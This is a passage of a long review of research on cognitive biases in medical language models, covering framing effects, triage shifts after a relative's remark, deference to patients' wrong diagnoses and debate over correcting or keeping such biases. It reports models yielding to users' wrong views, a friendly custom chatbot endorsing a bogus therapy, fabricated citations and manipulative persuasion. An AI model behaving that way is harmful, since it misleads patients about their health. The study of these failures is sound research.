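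Some of the sentences don't match the biases they are meant to represent. Schmidgall et al. label the sentence about colleagues "false consensus bias", which in people means overestimating how many others share their view. A model that follows this sentence is deferring to a supposed majority, which is closer to the bandwagon effect. Following the sentence about what doctors most often diagnose is arguably not a bias, since that sentence misleads here only because the researchers always paired it with a wrong answer.

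A short warning about the specific bias raised accuracy by 3.5 to 6.5 points in five of the six models, but not back to its original level. Worked examples had mixed effects. After seeing one biased answer and one correct answer, GPT-4 averaged 75.2% on the biased questions, higher than its original score on the unbiased ones, so the examples probably helped it with exam questions in general. Llama 2 did worse when given the same kind of examples, possibly because its limited context length made the longer prompts harder to handle.

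Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested ten biases with cases that called for a recommendation. They wrote each case in two versions with the same clinical facts and had GPT-4 answer as 500 imaginary clinicians who differed in specialty, experience, gender and location. According to Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, GPT-4 was strongly biased in nine of the ten cases. These are three of them:

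| Difference between the versions | GPT-4's answer | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer surgery described by survival or by mortality | Recommends surgery | 75% | 12% |
| Case begins with coughing up blood or with a history of lung disease | Lists a blood clot in the lung as a possible cause | 100% | 26% |
| Patient did badly or did well after treatment | Calls the treatment inappropriate | 85% | 0% |

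The gap on the surgery question was 63 points, compared with 34 points in earlier studies of doctors. GPT-4 was much better than doctors usually are at combining a test result with the prevalence of a disease, and it answered correctly about 94% of the time whether the disease was common or rare.

These percentages are precise for the ten cases, but 500 personas played by one model are not 500 independent clinicians, and each bias was tested with only one case. The results also varied between models. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect on the surgery question, and pressing it to order a test made it less likely to do so.

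Warning GPT-4 about cognitive biases did little to reduce them. In a follow-up study, *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) added the sentence "Please keep in mind cognitive biases and other pitfalls of reasoning" to ten cases. The answers became 50% longer and discussed cognitive biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%, and none of the biases disappeared. *In the era of AI, cognitive biases are not exclusive to humans* (Glover) adds that only 5% of the answers named the right bias. They mentioned anchoring most often, though it was irrelevant to all ten cases. A reader could easily mistake these longer answers for more careful ones.

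All these models are now old, but newer reasoning models have not clearly solved the problem. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* compared Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 with their reasoning versions on BiasMedQA and found that reasoning did not consistently prevent bias in either. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* found that reasoning models were still biased and gave inflexible recommendations, though inflexibility alone can make a model look less biased.

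### When a relative plays the symptoms down

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, including advice on how soon to see a doctor. Within weeks, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people were using it daily, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Days after the launch, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether its advice changed when a patient mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms.

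They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, with and without measurements such as laboratory results, which made 60 vignettes. They presented each vignette under 16 conditions, covering every combination of the patient's race (Black or White), the patient's gender, the presence or absence of the family remark, and the presence or absence of a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health gave 960 answers in all. In each, it had to choose one of four levels of urgency:

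- monitor the problem at home
- see a doctor in the next few weeks
- see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- go to the emergency department now.

Three physicians decided which levels were correct. Half the vignettes were clear cases with one right answer, and half were edge cases in which two neighbouring levels were acceptable.

For the edge cases, the researchers counted how often ChatGPT Health's recommendation differed from the one it gave for the plain version of the same vignette, which had a White male patient, no remark and no barrier to care. It differed in 8 of 240 answers without the family remark (3.3%) and 32 of 240 with it (13.3%). The 3.3% is slightly low because the answers without the remark include the 30 plain ones, which cannot differ from themselves. Excluding them raises it to 3.8%.

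The researchers summarised the effect as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. From the raw counts here, it is

(32/208) / (8/232) ≈ 4.5

Ramaswamy and colleagues report a much larger odds ratio, 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Their statistical model compares answers to the same vignette, and answers to some vignettes shift more easily than others. Each of the 30 vignettes had eight answers with the remark and eight without it. If all 40 shifts came from six vignettes, 32 of their 48 answers with the remark would have shifted, and 8 of their 48 without it. The odds ratio within those six would be (32/16) / (8/40) = 10, even though answers to the other 24 never shifted.

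Across all the edge cases, the remark made a shift about four times as likely, not 11.7 times as the odds ratio might suggest. The interval is wide because only 40 answers shifted.

Ramaswamy and colleagues call this effect anchoring, but the name fits poorly. A relative's opinion, unlike the spin of a wheel, may come from having seen the patient. And if the remark worked as an anchor, playing symptoms down should lead to less urgent advice, but only 21 of the 40 shifts went that way. Eight of the 40 happened without the remark, so between 13 and 21 of the 32 shifts that followed it were towards less urgent care. One of the journal's reviewers described the remarks as "false reassurance/alarm", and if some of them were alarming, that could help explain the shifts towards more urgent care. "Sycophancy" doesn't quite fit either, because the opinion isn't the user's own. It is safer to say that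 a reported opinion made borderline advice less stable.

In edge cases, the advice nearly always remained acceptable, with only 3 of the 480 answers falling below the lowest level that the physicians considered safe. In clear cases that required a doctor within 48 hours or an immediate trip to the emergency department, ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 17.9% of answers without the remark and 13.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. A sensible adviser might also give weight to a relative's opinion only when the symptoms don't make the right advice clear.

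In one case, a much less relevant detail had a larger effect. When a patient described suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis line banner in all 16 conditions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results, which are no reason to withhold it. But when the researchers wrote five more scenarios, the banner never appeared in four of them, and in the fifth it appeared more often with the results than without them. This looks more like unreliability than bias, though it could be just as dangerous.

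### How much of the error comes from the test

The study's headline result was that in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the physicians had decided that the patient should go to the emergency department. These answers came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma scenario accounted for 28 of the 33. When the researchers later tested four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, all 128 answers were right.

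Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, investigated how much of this error came from the test. The original prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question first. In one experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used their own asthma case to test five models, changing only the answer format. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 rose from 4 of 25 to all 25, and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to all 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

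In an earlier version of their paper, the researchers concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance. They withdrew that claim in the latest version because a second experiment suggested the opposite. In that experiment, they tested six models on the plain versions of the 60 original vignettes. They varied the form of the answer, and they either kept the original wording of the case or rewrote it as a patient might put it.

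| Wording | Answer | Acceptable advice, all vignettes | Advice not urgent enough, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Here, the models did best when they had to choose a letter. But the 50% in the last row overstates how bad the free-text advice was. To score it, two language models had to assign each answer to one of the four levels. Every emergency answer they marked as not urgent enough was just one level too low, and typically it told the patient to get help the same day. Many answers were also conditional, such as advice to check blood sugar now and go to the emergency department if it was high. In real use, the patient could report the reading and get further advice, which a test with only one message cannot measure.

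Forced multiple choice therefore doesn't explain the errors in general. It caused failures on one asthma case, but models scored better with it on the 60 vignettes. The format can clearly change the measured error rate a lot, but part of the reason may be that the advice itself changed, since the models wrote a new answer in each format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region.

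They tested the family remark only in a smaller check outside the main experiments, using two models and the two emergency scenarios without measurements. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 answers, with or without the remark. For ketoacidosis, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in all eight answers without the remark but only one of eight with it. For asthma, it did so in five of eight answers without the remark and two of eight with it.

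The ketoacidosis result is more worrying than any effect the remark had on ChatGPT Health, because the case is a clear emergency and the advice became less urgent. But it comes from one model and one scenario. The replication provides no evidence about the edge cases, where the original effect appeared, so the original study is still the only evidence for the odds ratio of 11.7.

### Patients who have already chosen a diagnosis

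A patient who is sure of the wrong diagnosis is a stronger influence than a passing remark from a relative. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) simulated such patients using the unaltered exam questions behind BiasMedQA. GPT-4o mini played both an ordinary patient, who gave a full and balanced account of the case, and a biased one, who believed a tempting wrong answer from the exam. The biased patient stressed whatever fitted that answer and played down the rest, but was instructed not to leave anything out. The model being tested never saw the original case. It talked with the patient for three rounds and then chose one of four answers.

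Zuo and colleagues also tried a division of labour in which one model talked to the patient and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, read the transcript and chose the answer. This table shows the percentage of correct answers with each arrangement:

| Model talking to the patient | Own answer, ordinary patient | Own answer, biased patient | o1-mini's answer, ordinary patient | o1-mini's answer, biased patient |
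|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 85.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 81.0 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 78.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 78.5 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 78.3 | 65.8 |

When the models answered for themselves, the biased patient lowered their scores by between 7 and 39 points. GPT-3.5 chose the patient's diagnosis in 81% of its errors, or about 61% of all its answers, so it was not guessing at random, even though its score of 25% is what random guessing would give. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most resistant model by this measure, chose the patient's diagnosis in 47% of its errors, or 16% of all its answers. If errors fell evenly on the three wrong options, a third of them would match the patient's diagnosis. That benchmark is a little too low, because the researchers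 gave the patient the most plausible wrong answer, which a model might favour anyway, but this is unlikely to account for 81%.

The researchers tried three instructions on the models that were answering for themselves. Telling a model to look out for the patient's biases raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 7.8 points but lowered that of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini by 2.5 points each. Telling it to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions made four of the six models less accurate. The most reliable instruction told the model to consider all relevant medical aspects and didn't mention bias. It helped every model, though only by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Making the models' output less random did not help, and it lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's accuracy by another 13 points.

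Handing the final answer to o1-mini worked much better, raising accuracy with biased patients by about 10 to 39 points for five of the six models, though GPT-4o's accuracy fell by a point. Zuo and colleagues describe this as recovering roughly 90% to 140% of the lost accuracy in those five models. Recovery can exceed 100% because o1-mini was also better at diagnosing ordinary patients, so part of the gain is unrelated to bias.

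A fairer measure of resistance is the gap between ordinary and biased patients when o1-mini gives both answers. That gap was still between 5.5 and 14.8 points. It fell from 39 points to 14.8 for conversations held by GPT-3.5 and from 22 to 10.6 for GPT-4o mini, but grew from 8.5 to 12.4 for GPT-4o. When o1-mini talked to the patient itself, it lost only 2.1 points. Much of the remaining gap therefore probably came from the transcripts, because the first model might have asked the wrong questions or endorsed the patient's theory, and o1-mini could not ask the patient anything more.

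This was a severe test, since the simulated patients were always wrong and never changed their minds. They also sometimes used textbook phrases that few real patients would know. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the slanted account rather than from deference to the patient. Doctors might also do worse with such an account, but the study didn't include any for comparison. The study appeared in June 2026 but tested only models from 2024, so the size of the losses is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

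### Positive and negative questions

Most people who ask a chatbot about a treatment haven't made up their minds so firmly, but their wording may still lean one way. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 6,614 pairs of questions about treatments, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?". Both prompts in a pair contained the same summaries of clinical trials, so the evidence did not change with the question.

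Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each answer meant that the treatment increased the medical outcome, decreased it, made no difference or had an uncertain effect. The two answers in a pair agreed 72.0% of the time. To find out how much of the disagreement came from the wording, the researchers also asked the models each positive question twice. Those answers agreed 76.2% of the time.

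The opposite wording therefore reduced agreement by 4.2 points, an odds ratio of about 0.80. With so many questions, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the models' ordinary inconsistency. They contradicted themselves on nearly a quarter of the questions even when the wording stayed the same, although some of those contradictions may be the judge's mistakes.

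Some pairs are also fairer tests of wording than others. In one pair, the first question asks whether any studies show that a treatment is good for a condition and the second asks whether any show that it is harmful, and the answer to both could be yes. Other pairs report that a friend did well or badly on the treatment, which is weak but relevant evidence. But the largest effect came from asking how effective or how ineffective a treatment is, which doesn't mention anyone else's experience. The effect was about as large with technical terms such as "uterine carcinosarcoma" as with plain ones such as "womb cancer".

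Longer conversations made the effect larger. Yun and colleagues wrote a four-turn script with two versions. In the positive version, the user asks how effective the treatment is, mentions a friend's success and good reviews online, asks for confirmation that they should get it, and thanks the model for its advice. In the negative version, the user asks how ineffective it is and ends by deciding against it. The models' answers to the two versions agreed 70.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% when the models went through the positive version twice. This 7.7-point gap was more than double the 3-point gap for single questions, and it generally widened as the conversation went on in most models, though not in GPT-5.1.

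Each turn of the script puts more pressure on the model as well as making the conversation longer. In the last turn, the user thanks it for a recommendation it may never have made. Agreement rates also don't show which way the answers moved. Lower agreement could mean that models give in to the user, but it would also occur if negative questions merely made the answers more erratic. Yun and colleagues could have checked this by asking the negative questions twice, too.

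## Whether health communication tools should be corrected

If irrelevant wording changes a health chatbot's advice, developers could correct the model or focus on how people use it. Some human-like patterns may be worth keeping in tools that have to persuade or imitate people.

### Correcting the model

One reason to correct the model is the number of people it advises. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. If a misleading detail made the advice worse for one in a thousand of them, it would affect over 230,000 people a week. Doctors have biases too, but a second opinion can help because another doctor may make different mistakes, while asking the same model again will often produce the same mistake.

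Users also have little chance of noticing the problem, because they usually see the answer to only one wording of their question.

In *Cognitive bias in clinical large language models*, Mahajan, Obermeyer and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on tools for doctors. They attribute up to 40,000–80,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to diagnostic and other medical errors, and link as many as 40–80% of these to cognitive biases. They fear that models will inherit and amplify these biases. Expert checking is only a partial safeguard. In one study they describe, pathologists were more likely to keep a wrong estimate of the share of tumour cells when a model's estimate agreed with it. The case for correcting public chatbots is stronger because usually no expert checks their answers before patients see them.

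Mahajan and colleagues suggest having models review their own reasoning. In simulated cases, GPT-4 made fewer anchoring errors when prompted to debate and revise its diagnosis. They still want clinicians to check the results, and they acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from standardised or simulated cases.

A model's wording can also affect readers' decisions. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that models changed the sentiment of the original text in 26.42% of cases, for example from neutral to positive. They then asked 70 people to read either product reviews or models' summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. The published claim that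 summaries made people "32% more likely" to buy refers to this 32-percentage-point gap; the relative increase was 62%.

The researchers chose summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, so the typical effect is probably much smaller. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), only about 1% to 2% of four models' summaries of Amazon reviews went from negative to positive, and the most common change was from positive to neutral. Saying you would buy a headset is also very different from agreeing to an operation. In Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, Alessa names summaries of healthcare documents as a higher-stakes case, but this experiment did not test them.

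Correcting a model can introduce a new bias. One method in the earlier version was meant to reduce changes of sentiment by making the model less likely to use words with negative associations. In a leaflet about surgery, those could be the words that describe the risks. UC San Diego reports that none of the 18 methods the researchers tried worked in every case, and that some made the models less reliable in other ways.

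### Acting on users, settings and rules

Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking*, argue that technical safeguards alone may be insufficient because much of the bias comes from the user. They identify three points at which confirmation bias can enter:

- **Asking:** people word questions to fit their beliefs, as when someone who fears chemotherapy asks whether it is dangerous.
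- **Selecting:** they prefer content that agrees with them.
- **Responding:** they challenge or dismiss information that contradicts them, while accepting agreeable information without scrutiny.

Search engines and social media already had these problems. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues think chatbots could make them worse by tailoring each answer to the user, in conversations that outsiders cannot easily observe.

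To illustrate this, they invented a frightened patient and compared how two versions of ChatGPT responded in similar conversations. One was standard ChatGPT, then running OpenAI's o1 model. The other was a custom version they had set up as a friendly and engaging companion, using tools that OpenAI offers to ordinary users. The patient expressed interest in "quantum therapy" and called conventional treatments poison. Standard ChatGPT pointed out that the therapy lacked scientific validation and suggested ways to check its credibility. The custom version matched the patient's enthusiasm and did not question the therapy.

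A single pair of conversations with a hypothetical patient cannot show how often either version behaves this way, but it does show that a friendly setting can weaken a model's safeguards without any instruction to give bad medical advice. Correcting the model may therefore not be enough if other people can change its settings. Still, the standard version handled the same patient well, which is a reason to build good behaviour into the model.

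Lopez-Lopez and colleagues recommend that users compare the answers to "What are the benefits of medical treatment X?" and "What are the risks of medical treatment X?" to see how much wording matters. Users could also give the chatbot a standing instruction to provide balanced evidence without treating discredited views as equally valid. They could plan ahead, for example by deciding to look for a conflicting answer whenever a response agrees with their beliefs. Chatbots could flag sound evidence that contradicts the user's beliefs.

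Their proposals for regulators include stricter standards for general-purpose chatbots that give health advice, public testing, and systems through which users and doctors can report problems. Regulators would monitor a chatbot throughout its life and step in if, for example, its users began refusing treatment their doctors recommended.

The evidence for relying on users to correct for bias is not very encouraging. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues report mixed results on whether people apply training about bias in real situations. In one study they cite, labelling search results by how well they reflected the consensus led people to choose less one-sided reading, but did not change how they interpreted what they read. In politics, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) found that people shifted towards a partisan model's views even when these conflicted with their own party's,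 and that prior knowledge of AI was only weakly linked to a smaller shift. Frightened patients are also among the people least likely to look for evidence against a comforting belief.

Rules are more promising because they don't depend on the patient's self-discipline. But Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, points out that public chatbots mostly operate outside the US rules for medical devices, which cover AI intended for diagnosis or treatment. Liu and Liu would regulate a system by what it enables people to do, however its maker describes it, and would require certification and reports of harm. These measures are compatible with correcting the model. If an audit found that irrelevant wording changed a chatbot's advice, the regulator would presumably expect the developer to fix it.

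### Keeping some human-like patterns

Few researchers openly defend keeping cognitive biases in health tools. Mahajan and colleagues come closest, but they only ask "whether zero bias is always optimal", since suggestibility might help a model adapt to its users. The question is reasonable because some training against misleading suggestions also makes models ignore correct ones. But a model that follows a suggestion only as far as the evidence justifies isn't biased, so this side effect is a reason to correct the bias carefully.

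Research on health messages provides a more substantial argument, although it concerns people's biases, not models'. Public health campaigns often choose a frame deliberately. *Concrete Messages Increase Healthy Eating Preferences* contrasts the American Cancer Society, which has emphasised the benefits of quitting smoking, with the US Centers for Disease Control, which has shown what smokers can lose, including their jaw bones and ability to speak. *The effect of promotional health message framing* argues that messages about losses motivate women to have mammograms by provoking loss aversion.

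*Identification of gain- and loss-framed cancer screening messages* found that 71.3% of the articles about cancer screening in Japanese municipal newsletters used neither a gain nor a loss frame and mostly gave facts such as dates and costs. It argues that these articles may have been less likely to motivate readers. If so, a tool that could write only neutral text might lead fewer people to get screened.

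However, a tool can write for people who have a bias without having the bias itself, just as a copywriter can describe losses vividly without being loss-averse. The tool needs to predict how people react, and it could do that while making consistent recommendations of its own.

The benefits of framing may also be small. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* reports a review of 16 studies in which whether messages described gains or losses made little or no difference to behaviour. The standardised mean difference (the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation) was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.15 to 0.03. This evidence is of low certainty, but it gives little support to the idea that loss framing saves many lives.

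Simulation is a better reason to reproduce human biases. A health agency might test a leaflet on a simulated audience before sending it to real people. *Implicit bias in digital health* (Gao, Feng and Jahng, 2025) discusses optimism bias, the tendency to think that one is less likely than others to become ill. This bias can lead people to neglect screening and vaccination, so a simulated audience without it could make a leaflet look more effective than it is.

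Gao and colleagues tested how well four models reflected public attitudes by asking each 42 questions from the World Values Survey, 100 times per question. Representation in online data strongly influenced how closely the models matched people's answers. This is a problem for health campaigns, because people who don't use the internet are often older or poorer and may be the ones a campaign most needs to reach.

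Leaving a model's existing biases alone would not create a realistic audience either. On the lung cancer question, GPT-4's framing effect was nearly twice as large as doctors', while the seven models Kraishan tested showed framing effects in the opposite direction from people's. A simulation needs biases of the right size and direction, which researchers would have to build in and check against real people.

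### Describing a 90% chance of survival

People disagree about whether a neutral wording exists. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* repeats an example from Tversky and Kahneman: a 90% chance of surviving the month after surgery sounds more reassuring than a 10% chance of dying. A tool that explains the operation has to choose a wording.

The tool's own recommendation is easier to correct, because developers can check that it stays the same across paired prompts without first finding a neutral wording.

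The explanation could give both figures: "Of 100 people who have this operation, 90 are alive a month later and 10 have died." *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* lists this approach among the recommendations of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) for tools that help patients choose between treatments.

Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, tested it on 404 medical students in China, using a harder choice. Of every 100 patients who had surgery, 50 survived the operation and 40 were alive after five years. All 100 survived radiotherapy, but only 20 were alive after five years. The students rated their preference from 1 (confidently choosing radiotherapy) to 6 (confidently choosing surgery). These are the average ratings:

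| Decision | Survival figures | Both | Mortality figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| For oneself | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.28 |
| Advice to a patient | 3.41 | 3.03 | 2.16 |

Framing had a significant effect only when the students were advising a patient. In that condition, giving both figures produced ratings closer to those for survival figures than for mortality figures. Two other experiments had similar results. Peng and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, people who saw only mortality curves were less interested in preventive surgery than people who saw survival curves or both. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* (van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues, 2020) describes the second, by O'Connor, and rates it as low quality.

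Giving both figures therefore doesn't produce a choice halfway between those made with either figure alone. This need not count against it, since a well-informed person wouldn't necessarily choose the midpoint. Mortality figures on their own may alarm people too much, or survival figures may reassure them too much even when the deaths are also given. We can't tell which from these experiments. The better argument for giving both figures is that people see both outcomes.

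Comparing treatments creates more ways to frame the same facts. Suppose a new treatment reduces deaths from 10 in 100 to 8 in 100:

- absolute reduction in deaths = 10% − 8% = 2 percentage points
- relative reduction in deaths = 2/10 = 20%
- relative increase in survival = 2/90 ≈ 2.2%
- number treated to prevent one death = 1/0.02 = 50.

"Cuts deaths by 20%" and "raises survival by about 2%" can both be true of the same treatment, but they give different impressions. In one study reviewed by van de Water and colleagues, people were more likely to favour chemotherapy when they saw the relative reduction in risk. The difference disappeared when everyone saw all four formats, but people found this more confusing than a single format. A health tool should therefore probably give the number of survivors and deaths for each treatment, out of the same total, and leave out the other formats unless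 the patient asks.

Some patients may want only the hopeful version. In another small study from the same review, 25 of 26 participants preferred the positive wording. A tool could give these patients the positive wording and make the other figure easy to find.

### Deciding what counts as correct

Someone also has to decide what a corrected answer should look like. For information about treatments, a group of experts already reviews the evidence on matters such as balanced information and explaining probabilities. Stacey and Volk (2021) describe this group, founded in 2003, in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*.

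But material written by experts often falls short of such standards. *Assessing the quality and communicative aspects of patient decision aids* found that 19 decision aids for early breast cancer, or 90% of those it examined, presented information in an unbalanced way. Some gave more space to one treatment, and many listed unequal numbers of advantages or disadvantages. A model trained to imitate existing decision aids could therefore learn to be unbalanced too.

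Experts also cannot settle every question for a patient. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* (Zohny, Allen and colleagues, 2025) cites the criticism that IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life and not by quality of life. In Peng and colleagues' example, surgery kills half of the patients during the operation but leaves twice as many alive after five years as radiotherapy does. A patient who most wants to be alive for the next few months has good reason to choose radiotherapy.

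A tool that treated a patient's preference for safety as an error would impose other priorities on the patient. Developers can correct false figures and inconsistent advice without knowing the patient's values, but whether a preference for safety is a mistake depends on those values.

### Persuading people for their own good

A health tool might also try to persuade people to do what experts think is best for them. Zohny and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which uses sound reasoning and relevant facts, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases. A message that gives true figures about the risk of missing a screening could be either, depending on what it leaves out.

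Some researchers suggest letting patients choose how a model talks to them. They had GPT-4 write conversations with a hypothetical breast cancer patient in four styles that ethicists had described for doctors. A paternalistic doctor recommends what seems best, while an informative one gives the facts and leaves the decision to the patient. An interpretive doctor helps patients work out what they value, and a deliberative one may also try to persuade them.

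This is a reasonable way to respect autonomy, because a patient who asks for a firm recommendation has agreed to some persuasion. But that agreement doesn't extend to manipulation. Patients may also choose a style that reinforces their existing beliefs, a risk Zohny and colleagues acknowledge. Their demonstration involved no real patients, so it cannot show how common this would be.

The risk of manipulation matters more if models are good at persuasion. Zohny and colleagues cite two experiments with GPT-4. In one, it was 87% more likely than a human debater to change someone's mind when both had personal information about that person. In the other, it lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. A tool with this ability could help someone abandon a dangerous false cure, or push someone towards a treatment they would reject if they saw all the facts.

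Everyone sees the same poster in a public campaign, so critics can complain if it is misleading, but a chatbot can give each person a different argument in private. A tool that openly states its aim and gives the full figures on request would be easier to defend than one that secretly selects whatever wording works best on each patient. The open tool might be less persuasive, but the evidence on gain and loss framing suggests that any difference might be small.

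### Whether readers trust neutral text

Correction might still have a downside if readers found neutral text unclear or unconvincing. Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence against this in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts*. They compared professional fact-checks of false claims about COVID-19 with articles on the same claims by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. By automated measures, the models' articles expressed less certainty, used fewer persuasive strategies and were harder to read.

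Readers still preferred the model's articles. Ninety-nine people each saw five pairs of articles and weren't told that a model had written any of them. About 62% of the 495 responses favoured the model's article for clarity, and nearly as many favoured it for completeness and persuasiveness. Participants praised the model's calm, neutral tone and found some human articles "angry" or "accusatory".

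This suggests that a neutral tone doesn't necessarily make health information less persuasive. However, the study did not test debiased models, and it measured preferences rather than changes in belief or behaviour. The human-written articles it used were all 250–350 words long, although the average in the full collection was 765, so the comparison may not represent professional fact-checking.

Readers' trust in the models' articles was not always deserved. Citations of reputable sources made the articles seem professional, but some of the citations were wrong or did not exist. Developers should therefore not use readers' approval as their main measure of whether a correction has worked.

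### Separate standards for separate tasks

Much of the disagreement comes from holding tools that advise, persuade and simulate to one standard. An adviser should give the same recommendation when only irrelevant wording changes. A persuader should be honest about its aim and present the facts fairly. A simulated patient should make the mistakes real patients make, and people should know it is a simulation. For example, Zohny and colleagues mention AI patients that let medical trainees practise difficult conversations. Trainees would learn little from a patient who was always calm and rational.

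Separate standards for health advisers and simulated patients would largely settle the dispute over simulation, since developers can correct an adviser's biases and also build a biased patient for research or training. They would still need to check that training a model for one task did not make it worse at another. For instance, a model trained to ignore its user's suggestions might be worse at playing a suggestible patient.

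The boundary between advising and persuading is harder to maintain. *Empowering patients in decision-making in radiation oncology* quotes the IPDAS definition of patient decision aids, which says they "do not advise people to choose one option over another", but most people who use a chatbot probably do want advice. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues also warn that casual talk with an AI companion can slip into health advice. A label on the product would not account for that shift, so the stricter standard for advice would have to apply whenever a conversation turned to a medical decision.

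If a woman asks a chatbot whether to have a mammogram, a screening campaign might want it to emphasise what she could lose by not going, while a decision aid would set out the benefits and harms of both choices. Removing the model's framing bias would make its answer more consistent, but someone would still have to decide whether the chatbot should aim to increase screening or to help her choose.
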